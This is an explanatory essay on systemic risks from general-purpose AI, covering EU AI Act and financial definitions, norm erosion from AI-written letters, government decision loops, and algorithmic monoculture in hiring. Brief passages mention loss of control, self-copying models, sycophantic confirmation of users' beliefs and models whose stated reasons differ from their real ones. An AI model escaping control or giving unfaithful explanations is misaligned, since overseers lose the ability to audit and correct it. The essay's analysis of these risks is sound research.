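# Systemic risks of general-purpose AI in society: democracy, inequality, healthcare and public infrastructure

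## What makes a risk from general-purpose AI systemic

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can draft a letter, summarise a medical record, write software and answer questions about an election. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to a society, an economy or a vital service. Research on systemic risks from general-purpose AI covers elections and public debate, jobs and income, healthcare, and public infrastructure. Some of it concerns sudden disasters, but much of it concerns models that behave acceptably in each conversation and still do damage because millions of people and thousands of organisations use the same few models.

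Economists used the phrase "systemic risk" for financial crises before it appeared in research on general-purpose AI. EU law now gives it a second meaning for AI, and an international panel of scientists uses it in a third way. Whether a forged recording of a politician counts as a systemic risk depends on the meaning used.

### One model, many products

The legal concept of general-purpose AI comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The Act's definitions set two main conditions (European Commission, *Article 3*). The model must display "significant generality" and handle a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of other systems or applications. Breadth within one field can be enough. *Risk Sources and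 Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts as general-purpose a biology model that can both solve chemical synthesis equations and write treatment plans.

A model has to be built into a system before it becomes a product. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a chatbot that combines a model, originally GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, with a content filter.

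Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. The provider develops the model and puts it on the market. A downstream provider builds it into a product, such as a program that drafts notes for doctors. A deployer, such as a hospital, uses that product in its own work. The patients at the end of the chain did not choose the model and probably could not name it. The chain can also be very short. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that builds its own model into its own chatbot has still put the model on the market. Someone who asks that chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so there is no hospital or employer to check the answer.

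This structure explains how one model reaches many sectors at once. Schwab and colleagues argue that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. Because the model serves so many purposes, no single application shows everything it can do. Systems presumably inherit many faults in the same way, but a downstream provider can add filters, instructions or further training, so a fault may disappear from one product and survive in another.

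### The older meaning, from finance

Suppose a bank fails while it owes money to a second bank. The second bank cannot recover the loan, so it fails to pay a third, and depositors at a fourth panic and withdraw their savings. *Systemic Risk*, a survey by De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) for the European Central Bank, treats this contagion as the narrow sense of systemic risk and compares it to an epidemic. The broad sense also includes a severe shock, such as a recession, that hits many banks at the same time without spreading from one to another. Authorities can halt contagion by lending to the bank in trouble, while a common shock calls for measures across the whole market. De Bandt and Hartmann found that the statistical tests of the time often could not distinguish the two.

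After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board how to recognise the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. Their reply, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), contains what has become a standard definition. Systemic risk is a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy, meaning the production and purchase of goods and services. A fall in share prices that makes people poorer does not qualify unless it also disrupts financial services.

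The same guidance gives three signs of systemic importance: an institution's size, how hard it would be to replace, and how closely it is connected to others. Small institutions can also matter if they get into trouble together. The underlying problem is that each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to count the losses its failure would impose on others.

Economists have never fully agreed on what "systemic risk" means. The ECB's *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009) acknowledged that no definition was generally accepted. Alongside contagion and common shocks, it described a slower danger, in which imbalances such as a lending boom build up over years and then unwind. EU financial law nonetheless uses a definition close to the 2009 guidance, found in the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the stability of the EU's financial system.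 EU law therefore has separate definitions of "systemic risk" for finance and AI.

### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act packs its definition into one long sentence, which is easier to follow in pieces.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the Act also presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

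The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Read literally, this means very wide use could be enough by itself to meet this condition. The harm may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so regulators need not wait for it to happen. This fits the Act's general notion of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

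Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the provider through downstream products to deployers and the public. If a shop connects a reliable model to an out-of-date price list, its chatbot will misquote prices. That mistake does not meet this part of the definition, even if it affects many customers, because it cannot spread to anyone else's product.

Article 3 puts no number on "significant" or "at scale". Some help comes from the Act's preamble, whose recitals explain the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives these examples of systemic risks:

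- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety
- negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security
- the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content

According to the recital, the risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, the tools it can use, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. It then lists dangers that international discussions had already identified, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The last danger listed is an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city, field of activity or community.

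That chain reaction is the only part of the AI Act's definition that a banking economist would readily recognise. The rest of the definition does not require one failure to cause another. In finance, the harm has to pass through the breakdown of a system of linked institutions. Under the AI Act, a risk could be systemic if a model could harm a very large number of unconnected people, even with every institution still working. Gipiškis and colleagues remark that the financial definitions can be "somewhat broader". They are broader in that they do not tie the risk to a particular technology, but they cover a much smaller part of social life.

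The financial concept is still useful. De Bandt and Hartmann's common shock describes shared-model error well, where many organisations repeat a mistake because they rely on the same or similar models. The question of how hard an institution would be to replace applies equally to an AI provider that hospitals or ministries depend on. The two meanings of systemic risk coincide when banks adopt AI, which *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee.

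### Individual harm, misuse and loss of control

The scientists' usage is different again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- malicious use, which includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons
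- malfunctions, which include unreliable answers and loss of control
- systemic risks, under which the authors discuss only the labour market and human autonomy

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to get it back.

Bengio and colleagues word their definition of systemic risks in two ways. In the introduction, these are risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In the glossary, they arise from changes in human behaviour, organisational practices or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The glossary wording is close to the reverse of the AI Act's, which ties the risk to capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note in both places that the EU uses the term differently. Their list of systemic risks is short partly because of the report's scope. The 2026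 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, so their absence does not mean they were found to be minor.

Separating the cause of a harm from its scale removes much of the confusion. "Misuse" and "loss of control" describe how a harm starts, either because a person intends it or because an AI system acts outside human control. "Individual" and "systemic" describe how far it extends. A deliberate cyberattack, for example, can shut down one dentist's computer or a national payment network. Recital 110 follows this logic and lists misuse and problems of control among the things that can make a risk systemic. Bengio and colleagues keep the groups apart, which suits a review because the evidence and the remedies differ, but their glossary includes a case that belongs to both groups.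 In "passive loss of control", people hand over so many decisions to AI that human control wears away, even though no system resists human control and nobody intends the result. This happens through widespread adoption, which is how they define a systemic risk.

### Three cases

When a chatbot tells one woman the wrong dose of a medicine, it has malfunctioned and the harm is individual. That harm can still be severe. If she dies, the event meets the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a person's death. Severity alone does not make the harm systemic, though. If the cause was a garbled question or a temporary fault in one product, the harm is limited to her case.

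Now suppose the wrong dose comes from the model itself, and a thousand clinics use software built on that model. In finance this would be called a common shock without contagion, because the error reaches every clinic from the same source and doesn't spread from one to another. Say it affects ten patients a year in each clinic, and doctors catch nine of the ten mistakes. Each clinic then harms one patient a year, too few for anyone there to suspect a pattern, but together the clinics harm a thousand. A patient who seeks a second opinion may well get the same wrong answer from another clinic that relies on the model.

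The clinics seem to meet two parts of the AI Act's definition, since public health suffers and the fault spreads down the value chain. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is hard to argue if an older and weaker model would make the same mistake. Recital 110 supports calling the risk systemic, because it lists reliability and reach among the relevant factors, so a lawyer could argue either side. Under the glossary definition of Bengio and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether the clinics had changed how they work, for instance if doctors had stopped checking doses themselves.

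Bengio and colleagues would classify the forged recording, in which someone uses AI to fake a candidate's voice admitting to taking bribes, as malicious use. Under the AI Act it could also be part of a systemic risk, depending on the circumstances, because Recital 110 includes effects on democratic processes. A clip that circulates in one town before a council election wrongs the candidate and some voters, while the same clip on the eve of a close national election might change who governs. If the forger used a tool that can only copy voices, however, no general-purpose model was involved and Article 3(65) does not apply.

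Forgeries can do wider harm even when each one fails to deceive anyone. If fake recordings become common, voters may stop believing genuine ones, and a candidate recorded doing something wrong can dismiss the recording as fake. No single forger intends that outcome, and it may be impossible to identify a victim.

### A catalogue of what researchers fear

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to list these dangers. It uses the AI Act's definition and draws on a search of three academic databases for English-language work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk". The search found 1,452 unique documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, then checked the remaining 112 documents more closely and included 86 in the review.

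Uuk and colleagues drew 13 categories of risk from these: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 causes or contributing factors. Several apply directly to the clinics: "algorithmic monoculture", where a few models dominate and their failures repeat wherever they are used; automation bias, or trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny; dependency on particular providers; and the difficulty of noticing subtle or slow harm. They conclude that systemic harms seldom have one source and usually accumulate, as climate change does.

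The list is much wider than the two topics that Bengio and colleagues treat as systemic, but the difference is mostly a matter of convention. Three of the eight people who wrote the taxonomy, Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, also worked on the 2026 international report. Regulators use a different, far shorter list of risks, which every signatory of the safety chapter in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must assess.

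Uuk and colleagues say that they describe how the literature characterises systemic risks and do not judge whether any of them is plausible. They list their categories alphabetically, not by severity. Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team sorted them in a rapid first reading, with a fuller analysis to follow. The search terms probably shaped the result too. A search for "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm" will find papers about rogue AI and weapons, but could easily miss a study of biased hiring or hospital software that doesn't use those terms. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist of what to investigate, but including a risk in it is not evidence that the harm is happening or likely.

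## How a model can follow its instructions and still breach social norms

A model can do exactly what its user and its provider want and still breach a social norm. The harm in such cases is harder to identify than that of a wrong drug dose or a forged recording of a politician. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a warm condolence note to an employee whose mother has died, and sends it unread. The note is what he asked for and breaks none of the provider's rules, but if the employee learns how he produced it, she may well feel insulted, and her colleagues would understand why.

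He has breached a social norm. One such note does little damage, but general-purpose AI models write for many people who live under different norms. If the same mismatch recurs across all of them, it could erode practices that a society relies on.

### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, gives four conditions for a social norm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out her account of the expectations behind them. A rule for a certain kind of situation is a social norm in a group when enough members meet these conditions:

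- They know that the rule exists and applies to that situation (contingency).
- They believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations).
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations).
- They prefer to follow it provided that they hold those beliefs (conditional preference).

A pharmacy customer in a hurry would gain by jumping the queue, but she joins the back because everyone else has queued and would object if she didn't. If she arrives to find a crowd jostling at the counter, she jostles too. People differ in how many others must ignore a norm before they give up on it themselves.

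Officials enforce laws with formal penalties, while people who breach a social norm face gossip, open criticism or exclusion, and sometimes nothing at all. Moral principles are harder to separate from norms. Bicchieri's test is to ask someone who normally tells the truth whether he would still do so if people systematically lied. If he would, honesty is a moral principle for him, because it doesn't depend on what he expects of others. Preferences don't depend on such expectations either. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. A model can satisfy a user's preference and still breach a norm, because the preference is what one person wants from the model, while the norm consists of what many people expect of each other.

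The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival to Bicchieri's theory, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which a norm exists when a significant share of a group supports a principle and a significant share knows this. The two theories can give different results for new technology. If most people think writers should disclose their use of AI, and know that most others think so, a norm of disclosure exists under Brennan and colleagues' theory even if hardly anyone discloses. Under Bicchieri's, people who see nobody disclosing lack one of the expectations that would lead them to comply.

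### Why instructions leave most of the rules out

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which are incomplete because nobody can specify what a worker should do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to AI with the example of a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and culture fill the gap in her contract. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it will knock it over.

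Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have changed the problem. Researchers once worried about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. A language model has learned that distinction from its training text, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

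This deals with the ordinary vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered harder cases. In one, the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A model could have been trained on descriptions of all these customs and still fail to identify which one applies in the room where it is working.

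### How norms enter a model

A language model first learns to continue text that people have written. That text is full of praise, complaint and apology, so the model learns what people approve of in many settings and can reproduce the norms of many communities. Leibo and colleagues call models at this stage "pluripotent", because a short prompt can make the same model imitate a righteous person or a psychopath.

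The provider then narrows the range through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate alternative answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that raters can apply the company's scoring guide the way jurors apply the law, following it as it is explained to them whatever they think of it. If so, the model may not end up with the raters' own norms, and their nationality matters less than who wrote their instructions.

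Providers also set out their choices in a model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. Some train on it directly through constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges answers against written principles and the provider uses those judgements to train the model further. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (working draft, March 2026) that the developer alone controls this document, though political pressure, regulation and competition influence it.

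Finally, the model is deployed, and the deployer can add instructions, for example to address people formally. Otherwise the model has little information about the context. As Leibo and colleagues observe, a person using a chatbot knows who she is and why she is asking, but the chatbot receives only what she types. Providers have responded by giving chatbots the careful manner of a corporate helpline. They also have a commercial reason to do this, because people may treat a chatbot's words as the company's own, whereas a social network mostly carries other people's words.

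Assistants with long-term memory now fill part of this gap. But they mostly store information about the user, and the expectations that matter are often those of someone else, such as the bereaved employee, who never spoke to the chatbot.

### Applying the wrong community's norm

The simplest failure is to apply a norm from one setting in another where it doesn't belong. Leibo and colleagues give the example of automated filters, which often score drag performers' affectionate insults as toxic. They argue that a single standard for every setting would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody.

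The best evidence on whose values models express concerns politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models on 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They first asked a model to tell them about someone, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because models' answers to direct questions about their opinions change with small changes in wording. They also labelled each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, so they could compare a model's average rating of, say, supporters of the European Union with its rating of opponents.

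The ratings varied with where the model was built. US models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Ratings also differed between models from the same country. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more highly than xAI's Grok did, and Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty.

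The same model also gave different ratings in different languages. These differences are weak evidence of sensitivity to local norms, because language is a poor guide to a person's community. Someone writing in Arabic may live in Cairo or Marseille, and a Spanish speaker in Lima may share few political assumptions with one in Madrid.

These results are only indirect evidence about norms, since an opinion of a politician is not a rule of behaviour. The models date from 2024, so the findings about particular companies may no longer hold. Buyl and colleagues did not try to explain the differences, and their sample contains too many Westerners and too few Africans. They also warn against reading the results as a list of biased models to be corrected. In their view, neutrality is itself culturally defined, and a government that tried to enforce it could easily abuse the power.

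### Keeping the letter of a practice and losing its point

A different failure can occur even when everyone involved shares the same norms. Some practices are useful because a person has put effort into them or taken responsibility for the result. A model can perfectly reproduce the visible part of such a practice without the human effort or responsibility that makes it useful.

Leibo and colleagues give letters supporting an academic's bid for a permanent post as an example of something people do because it is appropriate, even though it takes effort. That effort also makes the letters informative. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 using the example of education, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise. Suppose an employer can't observe ability but pays more to applicants with a degree. If studying is sufficiently harder for less able applicants, only the able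 ones will get degrees. A degree then identifies the able applicants even if it teaches them nothing.

Suppose a professor is willing to spend up to four hours on a recommendation letter for any student. A detailed letter for a student she supervised for two years takes three hours, because she remembers the work. For a student she knows only from lectures, it would take eight, because she would have to read his essays and interview him. So she writes two detailed pages for the first student and a polite paragraph for the second. The selection committee can tell from the detail alone which student she knows well.

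With a chatbot, a letter for either student takes fifteen minutes. The professor pastes in a CV and a few notes, and both students get two fluent pages. The committee loses the signal because both letters now take the same effort. Making letters more laborious for everyone, for instance with a long compulsory form, would not restore the signal.

Bicchieri's theory suggests that a norm can disappear once people stop expecting others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community that a large group of thieves joins. People no longer expect honesty from others, so they see no reason to be honest themselves. A professor who believes that her colleagues generate their letters is in a similar position. Her own plain letter may look lukewarm beside theirs and hurt her student, so she has a reason to stop writing letters herself even if she values the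 practice.

This argument is theoretical and open to objections. Letters were never a perfect signal, since some referees reuse old ones and others ask the candidate to write a draft. Using AI doesn't always destroy the information either. A referee who supplies the judgements and examples herself, and lets a model improve her English, has still done the part that matters to the committee. A tool that shortens necessary but unrewarding tasks could also ease an unfair burden on women. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others showing that women take on more than their share of such work.

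The professor's signature still provides some assurance, because a committee can telephone her and hold her responsible for what she wrote. But committees that rely more on telephone calls will probably favour students whose referees they already know. The same problem arises in public consultations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that officials have treated a well-constructed submission as a rough sign of commitment.

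### One provider's norms in many countries' offices

In the cases so far, the people affected could at least complain to whoever used the model. Their position is weaker when the user is the state. A city might run an advice service on a foreign provider's model, and a woman might ask it whether she should give up her job to look after her father. The model may treat this as a question about her own wellbeing and career. Where people expect children to care for their parents, a local official would probably have started from that duty, or at least mentioned it. Neither approach is a mistake, but no elected body chose between them.

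Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this problem "normative centralization" and compare it with dependence on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that somebody is putting pressure on it, but a government that buys an AI model gets the developer's values as part of the product and may not notice any pressure. Even a model that is perfectly aligned with its provider's intentions can cause this problem if the government's values are different.

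In effect, a decision about public values moves from people whom voters can remove to the employees who write the model specification. Outsiders can read and criticise a specification if the provider publishes it, which they cannot do with the hidden ranking rules of social networks. It is uncertain how much the transfer matters in practice. Buyl and colleagues show that models from different regions describe the world differently, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain how such differences could reach public administration. Neither group measured whether using a foreign model changes how officials decide cases.

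### Can norms and models adapt?

Norms have survived new tools before. Readers used to take correct spelling as a sign of a writer's care, but once spell-checkers made it nearly universal, they learned to look for other signs. Norms can also change fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that smoking in public without asking became unacceptable within a short time, and that new norms can form rapidly even among strangers. Perhaps people will soon agree on when a machine may write a condolence note, and the present awkwardness will pass.

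Norms may change, but they don't reliably do so when they should. Corruption, for example, persists in societies that it is ruining. A new norm also depends on what people believe others do and think, and they can be badly wrong about this. Bicchieri cites a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon said he would rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similar misjudgements seem likely with AI, because people mostly use it in private and a good letter written with it shows no trace of its use. The tools also keep changing, so a norm that suits this year's assistants may not suit later ones.

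Customisation addresses the problem more directly. Leibo and colleagues imagine developers and communities making their own versions of a general model that a provider supplies with basic safeguards. A comedy-writing tool for a religiously conservative country would then differ from one for a secular country. The researchers cite evidence that fairly small, well-chosen sets of examples can teach a model particular norms. Providers already let many public bodies adapt models through instructions and further training.

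Customising a model takes work that some institutions and communities may be unable or unwilling to do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect defaults to matter most where an institution lacks the technical skill or legal mandate to change them, which probably describes many small municipalities. Leibo and colleagues see a problem in volunteer communities too, where every member benefits from a well-trained bot but would rather leave the training to someone else. Customisation can also be harmful. Leibo and colleagues mention that an extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and admit that they have no general answer to when a provider should intervene.

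Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reduce dependence on one company's choices. One capable government or university could adapt a model for a whole region or language group, so not every country needs its own experts. Buyl and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. They tested Teuken, a small German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its ratings in French and Spanish differed clearly from those of the other models.

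Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still see limits. A few suppliers control the chips that any model needs. Public buyers tend to choose the big providers, which offer support and contractual guarantees that adapted open models typically lack. Even a region with its own model has to decide whose values go into it. A Polish bishop and a Dutch liberal might both endorse "European values" but apply them in opposite ways.

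### Letting the public write the rules

One way to settle the matter is to ask the people who will live with the model. In an early experiment by Koster and colleagues (2022), described by Leibo and colleagues, players of a small economic game voted on ways of sharing out money. The researchers trained an AI system on simulations of those votes, and the policy it produced won a majority among new players. In another, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft a statement of a group's shared position, then revise it in response to each member's criticisms.

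Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the model specification by training a model on principles that members of the public had drafted. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, work of this kind has produced models that do about as well on safety tests as those trained on a developer's own rules, and that show less bias. Ordinary people can therefore write usable rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues now want such processes to be federated, so that different societies can reach different conclusions instead of having to accept a single world constitution.

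A good score on a bias test doesn't show that people accept the rules, especially people who were outvoted. Leibo and colleagues see this acceptance as the central issue. They think a society holds together because its members accept its ways of settling disputes, even when they disagree about values, so a fair procedure matters more than an accurate average of opinion. They also doubt some of the agreement that such exercises find. In one study, many groups wanted chatbots to put factual accuracy first, but those groups would presumably have disagreed about which statements are facts, for example about who won the 2020 US election.

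A public panel can also write down only what its members can put into words, and many norms are implicit. People notice when someone stands too close in conversation, for example, but cannot state the rule. Leibo and colleagues suggest that models could learn these norms as people do, from the approval and disapproval of those around them. Users can abuse this kind of learning. In 2016, a group of them deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues would guard against this by checking which users are trustworthy and testing new norms before a model acts on them, but someone would still have to decide whose disapproval counts.

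## How harmless uses add up to social harm

In much AI safety testing, testers ask a model a question and check whether that single answer is false, offensive or dangerous. A tester who reads one AI-written reference letter will probably find nothing wrong with it. Such letters become a problem for selection committees only once most referees use AI to write them, and no test of a single letter can reveal that.

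Volume alone can do harm that such tests miss. An office that can read 500 letters a week falls further behind every week if it receives 600, even if the extra letters are as good as the rest. Relying on the same model can also do harm, as with the thousand clinics whose shared model gets a dose wrong. A shared mistake like that is much harder to notice than a provider's outage, which all its customers notice at once.

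### Government as a loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace how such effects reach government. They use a model from political science that describes institutions as a three-stage loop. In the input stage, citizens send in demands and information by voting, petitioning, suing or commenting on draft rules. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, they announce the decisions with reasons, which citizens use to decide whether to appeal, protest or vote differently next time.

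Suppose a town plans to close a bus route. Residents write in, the transport office reads the letters and decides, and the town publishes its reasons. If chatbots draft the letters, people who rarely take the bus may sound as committed as people who depend on it. If the office uses a model to sort the letters, staff may not know what it left out. If a model also writes the published reasons, they may not be the ones that led to the decision, so residents could base their appeal on the wrong point. The town still consults residents, makes a decision and explains it, but the decision has less to do with the consultation, and the explanation has less to do with the decision.

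Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which the loop can fail, and they relate each to alignment:

- **Risks that persist however well a model is aligned.** Submissions overwhelm agencies, plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it, and power shifts to those who control AI as institutions come to need citizens' work and cooperation less. The last of these overlaps with what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.
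- **Risks that alignment methods cause.** Training that rewards safe, helpful answers also narrows the range of ideas a model expresses. Training that rewards answers users like encourages it to confirm their beliefs. The provider's written rules carry its values into other countries' administrations.
- **Risks that better alignment would reduce.** Officials and courts cannot audit a decision if the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

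The middle group is difficult for providers because a model that offers more varied answers may be less consistent and less safe. Better alignment would also only partly solve the auditing problem. Even if a model's explanations were faithful, it could make millions of decisions, too many for people to review, and trade secrecy could still prevent investigators from examining it.

### Three employers and one model

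When several employers use the same model, its errors can shut the same people out of every job they apply for. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, about eight applicants will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If all three use one model that always gives the same result for the same applicant, 200 will be.

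When three employers each turn away 200 of the same 1,000 good applicants, the number of applicants left with no offer depends on whether the employers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, 512 applicants get three offers, 384 get two, 96 get one and eight get none. If they share a model, 800 get three offers and 200 get none. An auditor who visited the employers one at a time could not tell the two cases apart, since each employer turns away 200 good applicants in both.

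Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. Let *p* be each employer's error rate, *k* the number of employers, and *c* the chance that all of them share one judgement of an applicant. When they share it, they all reject a good applicant with probability *p*. When they don't, the probability is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. So:

P(all *k* reject) = *c*·*p* + (1 − *c*)·*p*^*k*

With *c* = 0.5 this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which doesn't shrink as the number of employers grows. With ten employers, only about one good applicant in ten million would get no offer if mistakes were independent, but with *c* = 0.5 it would still be one in ten, so sending more applications would help little.

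Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, based a measure on this comparison. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected from the separate failure rates if failures were independent. In the example, the ratio is 25 for the shared model and 13 for the mixed case. On three fairness datasets, training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of it.

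Building different systems on the same general model had mixed effects on how alike their outcomes were. Bommasani and colleagues found more similar outcomes when they trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the model itself. Those experiments used much older models, but the way a deployer adapts a model seems to matter for newer ones as well. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found that the models resemble each other, though different prompts produce some variety. Two employers using the same model with different instructions would therefore have a *c* somewhat below 1.

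### When a more accurate model makes hiring worse

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that algorithmic monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens.

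In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that chooses second hires the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

A second opinion can help a committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring the top candidate in its first ranking, the committee can either hire the runner-up or rank everyone afresh. If the same person comes top again, the committee hires its new second choice, who is on average as good as the original runner-up. If someone else comes top, the committee gets a first choice instead of a second. Under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan set, the new ranking therefore gives a better second hire on average.

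Two firms that use the same hiring algorithm share one ranking of candidates instead of getting two independent ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would on average hire better people if they both kept their human evaluators. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm, since one that ranked candidates almost perfectly would easily outperform the two human evaluators.

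### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different providers would help employers avoid all this only if the providers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

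Models from the same company agreed more, as one would expect. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Progress could therefore lower *p* and raise *c* together. If *p* fell from 20% to 10% while *c* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of good applicants whom all three employers reject would fall only from 10.4% to 9%. (Those values of *c* are illustrative, as the agreement rates do not measure it directly.)

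Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, but a newer test had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared mistakes may not fully explain the vote's lower score, because weaker models can also outvote a better one.

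Employers can also reject the same good applicants without sharing anything, because some applicants are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the good applicants have conventional CVs that no employer misjudges, and the other half have unusual ones that each employer independently misjudges 40% of the time. Each employer's overall error rate is still 20%, but 3.2% of good applicants are now rejected by all three, four times the original 0.8%.

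Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the same two sets of results. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But this correction could also hide real similarity between models. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement vanished because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They concluded that the larger set contains some real monoculture, since its models cluster by developer and family, but that they could not tell whether the smaller set does.

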